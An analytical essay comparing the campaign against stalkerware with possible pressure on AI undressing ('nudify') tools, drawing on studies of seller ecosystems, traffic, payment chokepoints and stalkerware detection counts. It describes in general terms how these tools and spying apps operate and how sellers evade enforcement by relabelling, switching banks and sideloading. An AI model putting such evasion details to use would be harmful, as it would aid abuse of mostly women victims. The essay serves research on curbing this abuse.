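# What the crackdown on stalkerware teaches about curbing AI undressing tools

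## Stalkerware and AI undressing tools: what each does and who sells it

Stalkerware is software that companies sell to consumers for watching what another person does on a phone or computer, without that person's consent and without a lasting notice on the device. An AI undressing tool, or nudifier, is a website, app or chatbot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image of them. These images are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

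Stalkerware and AI undressing tools are both sold to people who use them against someone else. The buyer needs no technical skill, pays little and often knows the victim, who is usually a woman. From about 2018, campaigners, security companies, app stores, payment firms and regulators tried to push stalkerware out of the market, with mixed results. Researchers have since begun to ask whether similar pressure would work on undressing tools, and one of them, Cassidy Gibson of the University of Florida, has led studies of both. Whether it would work depends a good deal on how each product works and who collects the money.

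### How stalkerware works

The customer finds the app in an app store, in a smaller third-party store or on the seller's website, and then normally has to pick up the victim's phone and unlock it to install the app. This is seldom hard for partners, who often share access to their devices. The Coalition Against Stalkerware warns in *Information for media* that many survivors of abuse cannot safely refuse to hand over a passcode. Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2022) report in *Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware* that some victims install the app themselves under coercion.

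Once installed, the app is hidden and may show no icon or a disguised one. The stalkerware that the security company F-Secure detected most often in 2020 was sold as an anti-theft app. According to the Coalition, a stalker could hide it on an Android phone, block its deletion, track the phone's location, take pictures and screenshots, and record sound.

The app sends what it collects to the seller's server. This can include text messages, phone calls, photos, videos and web browsing, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation. The abuser reads the material on a website or in a companion app and, as Gibson and colleagues point out, never has to touch the victim's phone again. Because the victim's data reaches the abuser through the seller's computers, the seller takes part in the surveillance for as long as it lasts. Many sellers therefore charge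 by subscription, and the functions stop when the customer stops paying.

Most stalkerware sellers are companies that claim a respectable purpose for their products. Retina-X Studios, one of the developers that SecurityWeek names, sold MobileSpy, which was openly named for spying, and PhoneSheriff, whose name suggests parental supervision. Others market their products for monitoring employees or hint at catching a cheating spouse. Gibson and colleagues use the term "dual-use" for apps that were made for a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone, but that abusers repurposed.

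### The definition and the campaign

Such disguises made it hard to say what the word "stalkerware" covered. Before late 2019 the security industry had neither an agreed definition nor agreed criteria for detecting it, as NNEDV's *National Network to End Domestic Violence Joins Launch of Coalition Against Stalkerware* records, and companies struggled even to discuss the problem with one another. The definition that the Coalition then wrote is now the usual one. It covers software that

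- anyone can obtain directly, as an individual;
- lets a remote user monitor what another person does on that person's device;
- works without that person's consent and without "explicit, persistent notification" to them; and
- does this in a way that may facilitate stalking, harassment, violence, or the surveillance and abuse of an intimate partner.

The first condition separates stalkerware from the spyware that governments use, such as NSO's Pegasus. The Coalition does not accept that a phone's owner has agreed to monitoring merely because the installer had to hold the phone, unlock it or type in a password. The test also depends on what the software does. *Defining the Problem of Stalkerware* explains that a test based on marketing would miss most stalkerware, because it is sold as parental-control or anti-theft software. Borderline apps are still disputed.

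Eva Galperin, EFF's director of cybersecurity, started the campaign behind this definition. She had spent years studying the malware that states use against journalists and dissidents. In 2018 she learned that a security researcher she knew had sexually abused several women and had threatened to hack a victim's devices to keep control of her. Galperin estimated that she spent about a quarter of her working time over the following year as a sort of IT help desk and therapist for victims (Security Boulevard, *Stalkerware?*, 2019).

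Galperin's first success came in April 2019, when the antivirus company Kaspersky announced that it would show users an unmistakable "privacy alert" if it found any of dozens of listed apps on their phones, and let them delete or quarantine the app. She expected competition to push other antivirus companies to do the same. She also planned to put pressure on stalkerware companies through the criminal law, by asking state and federal prosecutors to indict their executives for hacking.

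Ten organisations founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware later that year. Kaspersky's *The stalkerware problem, and its solution* lists five security companies (Avira, G DATA, Kaspersky, Malwarebytes and NortonLifeLock) and five non-profits, all of which except EFF worked mainly with victims or perpetrators of abuse. The mix mattered because security engineers instinctively want to remove a malicious app, while domestic-violence advocates know that an abuser who notices the removal may turn violent. Membership has since passed 40, according to SecureMac's *Eva Galperin on fighting tech-enabled abuse*. In the same piece, Galperin recalls that the antivirus industry's reluctance to flag all stalkerware was one of her biggest early obstacles.

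### How an undressing tool works

The buyer of an undressing tool can use it without going near the victim. The buyer needs only one photo, which can be taken from a social media profile, and uploads it to a website. An image-generation model on the operator's server then replaces the clothing with a prediction of the body underneath. This technique, called inpainting, fills in part of a picture with whatever the model's training makes plausible. The result may pass for a photograph, but it does not show the victim's real body.

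The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) that most AI undressing tools use general-purpose image generators such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Anyone can download, modify and run these models, so operators seldom need to build their own. People with some skill can also run them on their own computers, so customers of the websites are paying for convenience.

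Some undressing sites provide the first image free but blur it or cover it with a large watermark until the customer pays. The abuse has already taken place by then, in the sense that the operator's server has produced a sexual image of someone who never agreed to it. Customers pay by subscription or buy credits to spend on individual images, using payment methods that range from cards to cryptocurrency.

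*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of these sites. The researchers collected names from non-profits that follow the subject and from articles ranking the "top" tools, until further searching turned up nothing new. They found 24 sites, four of which had gone offline by July 2024. They examined the other 20 by the walkthrough method, in which a researcher goes through a product screen by screen, as a new user would, and records what appears. Two researchers examined the first ten sites separately, and one of them examined the other ten after their notes on the first ten agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

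Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Seventeen displayed women in some degree of nudity on the landing page, and some of the advertising used the phrases "your girl" or "your girlfriend". Ten of the 20 sites required the consent of the person in the photo in their terms of service, and seven of those ten also showed customers this requirement during normal use of the site. None of the 20 tried to verify consent, and six never asked customers to confirm that they were adults.

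The sites often offered more than undressing. Nine offered to depict the person in a sexual act, and five rented out their model through an API, which lets another site send in photos and sell the results under its own name. Fourteen had some free feature, and eight of these offered free undressing, always with a blur or watermark.

Prices were low. Across 19 sites, an image on the cheapest paid plan cost $0.31 on average, with a range from $0.06 to $1.00. The average excludes a twentieth site, where a human "expert" did the work with AI tools for $20 an image. The four sites with a single all-inclusive subscription charged about $16 a month.

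Gibson and colleagues uploaded no photos because they thought it unethical to give anyone's image to the sites' operators. Their findings describe what the sites advertised, and some sites may have delivered less. They drew their sample from rankings and campaigners' lists, so it leans towards the sites that are easiest to find. That is a minor drawback in a study of how ordinary buyers encounter the trade, but the proportions may not hold across all undressing tools.

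A second study, by Kaylee Williams of Columbia Journalism School, had similar findings. *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025) reports that all 29 tools she studied could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could do so for men. Some of the others gave men female bodies. Twenty-six had a free trial or free tier. Williams included only tools that required users and subjects to be adults, so their operators were, on paper at least, the more careful ones. The products have also gained features since 2024. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reports that more and more of them can use one photo to show a person in a sexual pose or a short explicit video.

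### Who runs the sites

A stalkerware company usually has a name and a sales pitch it can defend in public. The owners of undressing sites are harder to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 80 percent of the 181 domains it surveyed had privacy protection on their registration records. It could identify only 14 corporate entities, and none was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership rules. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, while its terms of service specified Estonian law.

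There are probably fewer sellers than sites. The Institute studied 28 sites closely and found at least 12 clusters of domains with identical favicons, the small icons that appear in a browser tab. Matching icons could come from a shared template, but some domains also shared support addresses or servers, and one site's pricing page redirected customers to another site. An operator with several domains can aim each at a different audience and keep selling if one goes down.

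### The size of the trade

Santiago Lakatos, writing for Indicator in July 2025, reviewed 85 undressing websites by hand and produced what he and his co-author believed was the first estimate of the trade's revenue. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports totals of more than 18.5 million visitors a month and up to $36 million in revenue a year. The revenue figure is the upper end of an estimate, since outsiders cannot see the sites' accounts. It is not implausibly high, because over a year of such traffic it comes to about 16 cents a visitor, or half the average price per image that Gibson and colleagues found.

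In August 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published a larger count of 181 websites, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo, followed links from the pages they found, collected more links from social media posts, and checked each site by hand. The traffic figures are estimates from SimilarWeb, which models website traffic, and the Institute treats them as a guide to scale.

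The two counts cover different sets of sites, so we can't conclude from them that the trade doubled in a year. Lakatos counted sites that sell undressing as a service. The Institute also included face-swap sites, general image and video editors, and clothes-changing tools if they appeared in guides to undressing people and lacked safeguards against it. A general editor may have millions of visitors who never use it to undress anyone.

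Traffic totals for the largest sites depend heavily on which sites are counted. The Institute's top ten received 161 million visits in the three months from December 2025, or about 54 million a month. Ten of the top sites that Indicator tracks had just over 10 million visits between them in October 2025. The gap is much more likely to reflect a different choice of sites than a fivefold rise in two months. In 2023 the research company Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors at only 34 providers, so reading the three totals as a trend would suggest that the trade shrank before it grew.

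Indicator's data on ten sites is a better guide to the trend because it compares the same sites over time. Their traffic rose 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, so the market was roughly flat while platforms and governments were already acting against it. The data doesn't cover the months since.

All these totals cover only websites. They leave out bots on the messaging service Telegram, of which the Institute found at least 36, and the 135 app-store apps reported in the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026). They also leave out general chatbots such as Grok. Between November 2025 and the start of April 2026, the Institute counted over 428,000 posts on X asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance.

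### Differences that affect enforcement

If a stalkerware company shuts down its server, the surveillance stops for all its customers at once. Closing an undressing site stops it from making new images, but customers keep the ones they have already downloaded. Stalkerware also leaves an app on the victim's phone that security software may detect, though acting on the discovery may be dangerous. A woman whose photo someone uploads to an undressing site has no such app to find, and may learn of the image only when it reaches her or people she knows.

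Sellers of both products can claim a lawful use, but the claim is stronger for stalkerware. Parents monitor young children's phones. Adults may also make sexual images of themselves or agree to someone else making them, and some undressing tools are advertised for "creative expression". But that defence depends on consent, and Gibson and colleagues found no site that checked for it.

| | Stalkerware | Undressing tools |
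|---|---|---|
| Where the software runs | On the victim's device, with the data sent to the seller's server | Usually on the operator's server; skilled users can run a model at home |
| What trace the victim holds | A hidden app on her own device | None, unless the image or news of it reaches her |
| How long the buyer needs the service | For as long as the surveillance lasts | Minutes, for a single image |
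| What lawful use the seller can plead | Child safety, employee monitoring, finding a lost phone | Images of oneself or of consenting adults; for general editors, ordinary photo and fashion work |

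## When pressure on an intermediary works

The owners of undressing sites are hard to find, and most stalkerware companies claim a respectable purpose. Campaigners have therefore put much of their effort into intermediaries, such as app stores, search engines and banks, which don't sell these tools but carry, advertise, list or host them, or take payment for them. Intermediaries are easier to press than the sellers because they have known addresses and reputations to protect, but pressing them doesn't always hurt the sellers.

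An intermediary is a chokepoint if many sellers depend on it and cannot cheaply replace it. Pressure on an intermediary works when four conditions hold:

- sellers depend on it for a large share of their customers or revenue;
- it can recognise those sellers among its other customers;
- it has a reason to act, such as a law, a fine or bad publicity;
- substitutes cost the sellers or their buyers a good deal in money, time or effort.

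A company can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Sellers depend on domain registrars, for instance, because every website needs a domain name. But a seller who loses one name can buy another for a few dollars.

When an intermediary closes a route, some sellers and buyers give up (deterrence), and others move to a different route (displacement). Sellers can also stay and describe the product differently (relabelling), as when a spying app returns to an app store as a parental monitor. The intermediary may be unable to tell these outcomes apart, because the banned product disappears from its listings in each case. Only deterrence directly reduces the abuse, though displacement and relabelling can make a seller's business more expensive to run.

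### The banks behind spam

The classic evidence comes from the sale of medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software through junk email. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined which part of this business sellers would find hardest to replace.

Between August and October 2010 the researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam. Automated browsers followed the links to the shops behind them, and software grouped shops with similar pages. This let the researchers trace 69,002 domains to only 45 affiliate programmes. The programmes supplied the shops, handled payment and delivery, and paid spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent, on sales to the customers they sent.

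The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card for each. The card issuer authorised 76 of them, and 56 went through to settlement, when the money changes hands. The issuer's records identified only 13 banks that collected payments for the sellers, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam. The 95 percent figure is a share of advertising, which may differ from the share of sales. The figure also depends on all the shops in a programme using the same bank, as they did in the test orders with two exceptions.

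Other parts of the business were concentrated too, with a single Russian registrar having issued almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But new domains cost under a dollar each in bulk, and hosting that stayed up despite complaints cost as little as $30 a month. A new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly took such customers. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one of the banks was new to the list.

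The researchers proposed that US banks refuse card payments to the banks on such a list. A modest number of test purchases could keep the list current, and banks could update it faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when the card networks acted

In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that broke its rules. Owners of drug and software brands also began to make test purchases and report the merchant accounts that received the money. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes through this period by placing 429 successful orders over two years. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, which let them compare accounts that fell out of use after a complaint with accounts that fell out of use without one.

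| Result of the next purchase from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mainly led sellers to move to another bank. Purchases stopped altogether about as often with a complaint as without one, but the two trades differed. For pirated software, purchases stopped after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints had no visible effect in stopping purchases. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused an order because they recognised a test buyer.

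McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software manufacturer complained about all the programmes selling pirated software and pursued each new account they opened. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, a post reported that all the programmes had closed. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacy trade was larger and more profitable.

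Even sellers who found another bank could lose money when they switched. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could lose that money too, in many cases more than $1 million. When sellers stay in business, higher prices can be a sign that their costs have risen. Google (2015) reported that its measures against the bulk registration of fake accounts had raised the black-market price of a Google account by 30 to 40 percent.

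Relabelling was common. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for medicines. After Visa singled out those codes, the share of payments with false codes, such as those for cosmetics or groceries, rose to nearly 70 percent in the study's last two months. Two programmes selling pirated software removed the complaining company's products but kept selling other brands. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed.

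The campaign had advantages that would be hard to reproduce against undressing tools. Brand owners had trademarks to enforce and money for test purchases. A woman shown in a fake nude image usually has neither, so a regulator, a charity or the card network itself would have to look for the sellers' accounts.

### A simple model of the loss

Suppose that a route brings a share *s* of a seller's customers and that a fraction *r* of those customers find another way to the seller after the route closes. The seller then loses this share of its customers:

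*s*(1 − *r*)

Suppose a site has 1,000 customers a month, 400 of whom arrive through a search engine, so that *s* is 0.4. If the search engine removes the site and three quarters of those 400 find it anyway, the site loses 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent, of its customers. If only one quarter find it, the loss is 30 percent. Blocking a route that carries a lot of traffic can therefore have little effect if most customers find another way to the site.

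Repeat customers delay the effect. If half of the 1,000 customers already know the site's address, the search engine brings only 40 percent of the other 500, or 200. If *r* is 0.75, the site loses 50 customers in the first month, or 5 percent. The loss then grows towards 10 percent, because the site has fewer new customers who might return in later months.

Closing a payment route affects new and returning customers at once. McCoy and colleagues found that card networks carried over 95 percent of revenue at one large online pharmacy, so *s* for card payments was about 0.95. If a fifth of the customers who paid by card had been willing to pay another way, the pharmacy would have lost about 76 percent of its sales without card payments. Losing one bank reduces sales much less if the seller soon finds another, because nearly all the customers can then pay by card again.

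Which intermediary to pressure probably depends on whether customers keep paying. Stalkerware sellers depend on subscriptions, so a payment company that withdraws can cut off their income from existing customers. Someone who wants a single fake image may never return, so an undressing site would depend more on the channels that bring in new customers.

The formula measures what one seller loses, but abuse may fall by less. Suppose that 60 of the 100 customers lost in the search example go to a rival site. Then only 40 people are deterred, and *r* for the whole market is 0.9. If a new seller then attracts 50 people who had never bought before, there are 10 more buyers than at the start. Gibson and colleagues found that some undressing sites rent their model to other sites, so new sellers can enter easily.

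MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual images, shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off, which gave researchers a chance to look for such effects. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined three other forums before and after these events. To estimate what would otherwise have happened, they used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of each forum's other pornographic sections chosen to match earlier activity in its fake-image section.

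All three forums were busier than estimated. One had 737 more posts a week in its section for fakes, and 111 more newly active contributors. Another had 103 more posts and 11 more contributors in its AI section. A board for adult requests on 4chan, an anonymous message board, had 3,294 more posts a week. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there, and 86 percent were requests for fake sexual images.

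People moving from MrDeepfakes may explain part of the increase, but that site's contributors can't easily account for all of it. An extra 111 contributors a week over the 23 weeks after the events comes to about 2,550, though someone who returned after a two-month break could be counted twice. An earlier study found only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. The others may have been newcomers or people who had previously only browsed. Activity on that forum had also begun to rise in March, before either event, and image generators were improving throughout the period, which would raise activity in the sections for AI images more than in the comparison sections. The results are consistent with a high *r* but don't establish one, and they cover image sharing, not sales by undressing sites.

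### The argument from stalkerware

The case for repeating the stalkerware campaign against undressing tools has four premises:

1. Pressure reduced stalkerware.
2. It did so because intermediaries withdrew.
3. Undressing tools depend on the same intermediaries.
4. Their substitutes are no cheaper.

If any of these is false, the history of stalkerware gives less reason to expect success, though pressure on undressing tools might still work.

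It is hard to establish that stalkerware declined, since a seller who hides or relabels an app can drop out of the counts just like one who closes. If it did decline, the intermediaries may not have been the cause, because antivirus companies began warning victims in the same years. If those warnings caused most of the decline, much of the success would not be repeated with undressing tools, which leave nothing on the victim's phone for antivirus software to detect.

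Stalkerware and undressing tools also depend on intermediaries to different degrees. Undressing sites need hosting, a way to be found and usually a way to be paid, but they can do without app stores. General chatbots are harder to curb this way. Grok's images appeared on X, which belongs to the same corporate group and already had an audience, so Grok needed search engines and advertising much less than a small undressing site does.

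The premise about substitutes is the weakest. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nude images on 4chan, found that people there mainly used two families of open-source models, neither of which had effective protections. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that volunteers on 4chan also make images for others, often for free, which leaves no payment for a bank to block.

Stalkerware also has cheap substitutes. An abuser may be able to track a partner with an ordinary phone-finding app. To make images for free, a user must either learn to run a model or hand the photo to strangers and wait. Customers of undressing sites pay to avoid both. *r* is probably close to 1 for a regular on those forums and much lower for a teenager who would have clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity.

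### The case against removing tools one at a time

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that removing individual undressing tools achieves little because the system that supports them survives. They draw on more than a hundred sources to map 11 kinds of technology by role. Training datasets, AI models and the interfaces built on them are used to create the images, and distribution channels such as social networks spread them. Search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities help people find tools and images. Developer platforms and service providers supply the infrastructure, and payment processors allow the tools to make money.

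If an app store removes an undressing app, its operator can put the same model behind another interface. Similarly, after X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that other users could still reach it through Grok's own website and app. Models can also move between platforms. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied more than 5,000 of them to another platform, according to the news site 404 Media.

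Of 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed in May 2026, only five explicitly targeted companies that make or carry AI undressing technology. Most of the others applied to individuals who create, request or share the images.

The map shows which technologies are connected, but not how many customers or how much money each connection carries, so it can't show which intermediaries are chokepoints. Ding and colleagues leave the wider effects of closing any one part to later research. The campaign against pirated software is a partial counterexample to their argument. It closed merchant accounts one at a time, but it covered every programme and went after any new accounts they opened, and each replacement could take the seller weeks to arrange.

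## Whether stalkerware declined

That argument's first premise, that pressure reduced stalkerware, could mean that fewer people have it on their phones, fewer companies sell it, sellers earn less, or buyers find it harder to get. These changes don't always happen together. If half the sellers closed and all their customers moved to the other half, the number of victims would stay the same.

### Counts from security companies

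Most figures on victims come from companies that sell antivirus apps. Kaspersky compiles yearly counts from customers who agree to share anonymous data about threats on their phones. According to Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2023* (2024), the number of these customers with stalkerware fell from 66,927 in 2019 to 31,031 in 2023. Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) reports more than 34,000 for 2024 and 2025. This must be the total for both years, because adding it to the counts for 2021 to 2023 gives the 127,000 that the company reports for all five years. That averages about 17,000 a year for 2024 and 2025, a quarter of the 2019 count.

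Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware activity drops as glaring spying problem is revealed* (2023) also reports a steep fall. The share of the company's Android phone scans that found a stalkerware-type app fell from 0.7 percent in the summer of 2020 to 0.11 percent in June 2023. Kaspersky's count can fall just because the company loses customers, but this share doesn't.

Other companies recorded increases. Avast's *Stalkerware Grows 239% Worldwide Over the Past Three Years* (2023), which also adjusts for the number of users, reports a stalkerware rate that more than tripled between 2020 and 2022. ESET (2021) recorded almost five times as many detections in 2019 as in 2018, and a further rise in 2020, when Kaspersky's count fell by a fifth.

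| Year | Kaspersky: customers affected | Malwarebytes: share of Android scans | Avast: people targeted per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,173 | – | – |
| 2019 | 66,927 | – | – |
| 2020 | 53,870 | 0.7% (June to August) | 18 |
| 2021 | 32,694 | – | – |
| 2022 | 29,312 | Under 0.2% (from March) | 61 |
| 2023 | 31,031 | 0.11% (June) | – |
| 2024–2025 | Over 34,000 for both years together | – | – |

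In *Report shows stalkerware is not declining* (2023), the Coalition Against Stalkerware compared the Kaspersky and Avast figures and concluded that stalkerware had not declined.

### Why the counts disagree

Each security company sees only the phones that run its own product, so victims with no security app don't appear in any company's count. Nearly a third of the affected users that Kaspersky found in 2023 were in Russia and fewer than 3 percent were in the United States, which probably reflects where its customers live as much as where stalkers do. Data leaked in 2025 from a stalkerware seller called Catwatchful showed that most of the phones it was monitoring were in Mexico, Colombia, India, Peru, Argentina, Ecuador and Bolivia, according to Website Planet. Kaspersky had found 244 affected users in Peru, Ecuador and Bolivia combined in 2023.

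The counts also depend on which apps a company classes as stalkerware. Kaspersky includes only apps that meet the Coalition's definition, and in 2023 it found the most common one on 4,049 phones. If it had stopped counting that app at the start of the year, the 6 percent rise in 2023 would have been a fall of about 8 percent. Avast's increase may have come from classing more apps as stalkerware. The company reported that child-surveillance apps able to hide themselves had become some of the most prevalent stalkerware, and if it began flagging more of them during those years, its count would have risen.

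Kaspersky's peak in 2019 is a poor baseline for the same reason. The company introduced its new privacy alert that April. Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020) shows affected users rising from 4,483 in January to 11,052 in December. Publicity about the alert may have brought in customers who already suspected that someone was monitoring them. The number of affected users fell by 54 percent between 2019 and 2023, but by only 23 percent between 2018 and 2023.

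The Malwarebytes series starts during the first COVID-19 lockdowns, when stalkerware detections were unusually high. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware-type detections hit record high in 2021, but fell in second half* (2022) reports that monthly detections of monitoring apps fell by 39 percent from the first half of 2021 to the second, as governments relaxed restrictions, but stayed above their 2019 level. The company thought abusers might have gone back to earlier habits, or switched to ordinary technology as security apps caught more stalkerware. Some of the later fall would probably have happened without any campaign against stalkerware.

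Kaspersky's newest figure may partly reflect how many people installed its app. AV-Comparatives' *Stalkerware Test 2025* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the Android version was no longer on Google Play and had to be downloaded from the company's website. If Kaspersky gained fewer customers as a result, it would find fewer victims even if stalkerware had not declined.

Still, the reported declines are hard to dismiss, because antivirus companies sell protection against stalkerware and have little commercial reason to report that the danger is shrinking. Stalkerware probably became less common among Kaspersky and Malwarebytes customers after 2020, though nobody can say how much it fell among phone users in general.

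### What people report in surveys

Surveys can reach people who have no antivirus app. In January 2024 a research company working for Kaspersky interviewed 21,000 people online in 21 countries, and 7 percent said someone had secretly installed stalkerware on their devices. This is more than a hundred times Avast's rate for 2022, but the survey covered people's whole experience with current and former partners, while Avast averages monthly rates. Many respondents may also have meant something else by the word. Only 37 percent were confident they knew what stalkerware was, and fewer than a tenth of those could identify everything it can do.

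The 2024 survey repeated some questions from 2021. The share of people who had felt pressure from a partner to install a monitoring app fell from 15 to 10 percent. The share whose partner had installed such an app or changed settings on their phone barely changed, from 14 to 13 percent. Kaspersky's count was also nearly flat over this period, so the surveys are consistent with it, but they don't help explain the larger fall before 2021. The share of respondents who thought it was never acceptable to monitor a partner secretly fell from 70 to 54 percent.

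Much of this monitoring doesn't need stalkerware. In a 2023 survey of 1,000 people in the United States and Canada, Malwarebytes found that 62 percent had monitored a partner online, and 41 percent of those had done it without permission. The most common methods were reading a partner's messages and looking through their search history, and an abuser who knows the passcode can do both directly on the partner's phone. Stalkerware could therefore become rare without much change in how many people secretly monitor their partners.

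Evidence from support services also gives reason to doubt a large decline in stalkerware use. Emma Pickering, who leads the technology-abuse team at the British charity Refuge, wrote in Kaspersky's report on 2023 that more and more survivors were coming to the charity worried about stalkerware. She thought this was probably because stalkerware features were spreading in parental-monitoring apps. Greater awareness could also have brought more people to Refuge, so her account doesn't establish that use was rising.

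### What the leaked records show

The sellers' own records cover customers whose victims never installed an antivirus app, and many of these records have become public. Zack Whittaker, a journalist who has investigated the trade since 2020, counts at least 26 stalkerware operations that have been hacked or have exposed data since 2017 (*I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*).

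In February 2026 a hacker published payment records from Struktura, a Ukrainian company behind several surveillance apps. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* reports 536,000 records. They included customers' email addresses, parts of their card numbers and the app each had bought, according to *Stalkerware Data Breach* (Apostol, 2026).

Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025) describes an earlier, larger breach, in which a flaw in three related apps, Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie, exposed about 3.2 million customer email addresses. That is roughly a hundred times the number of affected users Kaspersky found in 2023. Some customers will have signed up without installing the app, and some may have used several addresses. But if only one address in ten led to an installation, these three apps alone would have been on 320,000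 phones at some time. The leaks are good evidence that antivirus counts include only a small part of the trade.

Customer records are much weaker evidence of whether the trade is growing, because they build up over the life of a business. The leaked Catwatchful records went back to 2018. The Struktura records have no payment dates. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, there would be 53,600 a year, but over two years there would be 268,000. The total would be the same whether sales had risen or collapsed. The total also isn't a count of customers, since a person who renews a subscription may appear more than once.

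Comparing the sizes of leaks doesn't show whether stalkerware declined. A later leak may be bigger because the seller had been in business longer or because the intruder copied more of its files.

These breaches also harmed the people under surveillance. The flaw in Cocospy and its sister apps left victims' messages, photos and locations open to outsiders. EFF drew attention to another network of apps whose shared security flaw put the private phone data of at least 400,000 people at risk, including voicemails and passwords. A woman in such a database may not know that she has lost her privacy, first to her abuser and then to strangers.

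### Sellers, revenue and access

The evidence of a decline is clearer for sellers. Galperin says in *Stalkerware Detection Test 2025* (2025), by the testing organisation AV-Comparatives, that the number of vendors has "noticeably decreased" and that several popular products are the same software under different brands. The number of products tested is weaker evidence. AV-Comparatives checked antivirus apps against 20 distinct stalkerware products in 2020 and 2021, and against 17 in a repeat test with EFF in 2025, but the testers chose popular products rather than trying to list the whole market.

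New products have kept appearing, however. Kaspersky reported in 2026 that it had identified 33 previously unseen families of stalkerware. A family can include several versions of one app, so this isn't a count of new companies. The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because fewer companies can serve just as many customers.

No yearly figures exist for stalkerware revenue, so the claim that pressure reduced it remains untested. Whittaker, who has seen financial records from some operations, writes that sellers have made millions of dollars, but we can't tell from this whether they earn more or less than they did in 2018.

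Buyers have to go to more trouble than before. In *Catch Me If You Scan*, Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings examined 82 versions of apps from four stalkerware brands, released between 2012 and 2025, and matched changes in the apps to changes in Google's rules and in Android. Apps on Google Play removed or disguised features, while apps sold elsewhere kept their invasive features by targeting older versions of Android with weaker protections. The researchers conclude that Google's rules mostly displaced the abuse.

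In September 2025, testers at AV-Comparatives were able to buy and install all 17 stalkerware products in their test. They chose the most expensive licence for each and used an ordinary Samsung phone running Android 15. They had to allow apps from outside the official store, and several sellers advised them to turn off Google's built-in protection. A determined buyer can follow these steps in minutes, but they may put off someone acting on impulse.

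### Why sellers closed

Few closures have a well-documented cause. The cases below are some of the best known, and they count related apps as one closure.

| Date | Apps | Apparent cause | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | SpyFone | Legal action | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned its maker from the surveillance business |
| August 2023 | LetMeSpy | Breach | The company had announced in June that hackers had stolen its user database |
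| By February 2024 | PhoneSpector and Highster | Unknown, possibly legal action | New York's attorney general had settled with their owner a year earlier |
| May 2024 | pcTattletale | Breach | A hacker stole data, published it and defaced the website |
| May 2025 | Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie | Unknown | A breach had come to light in February, and the apps' Amazon storage had disappeared |

The link to a breach is clearest for LetMeSpy, which announced its closure within weeks of being hacked (Cluley, 2023, *Privacy-invading LetMeSpy stalkerware announces it is shutting down after hack*). TechRadar reported in *Another top spyware firm has been taken down* that pcTattletale's website went offline after the attack. For Cocospy and its sister apps, Bitdefender could not establish whether Amazon had withdrawn its service or the operators had shut down because of the breach. If Amazon did withdraw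 its service, this would be the only closure of the five in which an intermediary played a direct part.

Stalkerware sellers often survive data breaches. Beyond Identity's *I spy another mSpy breach* recounts that mSpy lost data on some 400,000 users in 2015 and several million more customer records in 2018. A later breach exposed 2.4 million email addresses. After the first two breaches, Kaspersky still found the app on 899 of its customers' phones in 2023. Some sellers that seem to have closed may only have changed their names. TheTruthSpy, one of the brands that Vijay and colleagues studied, is now called PhoneParental and markets itself as a tool for parents.

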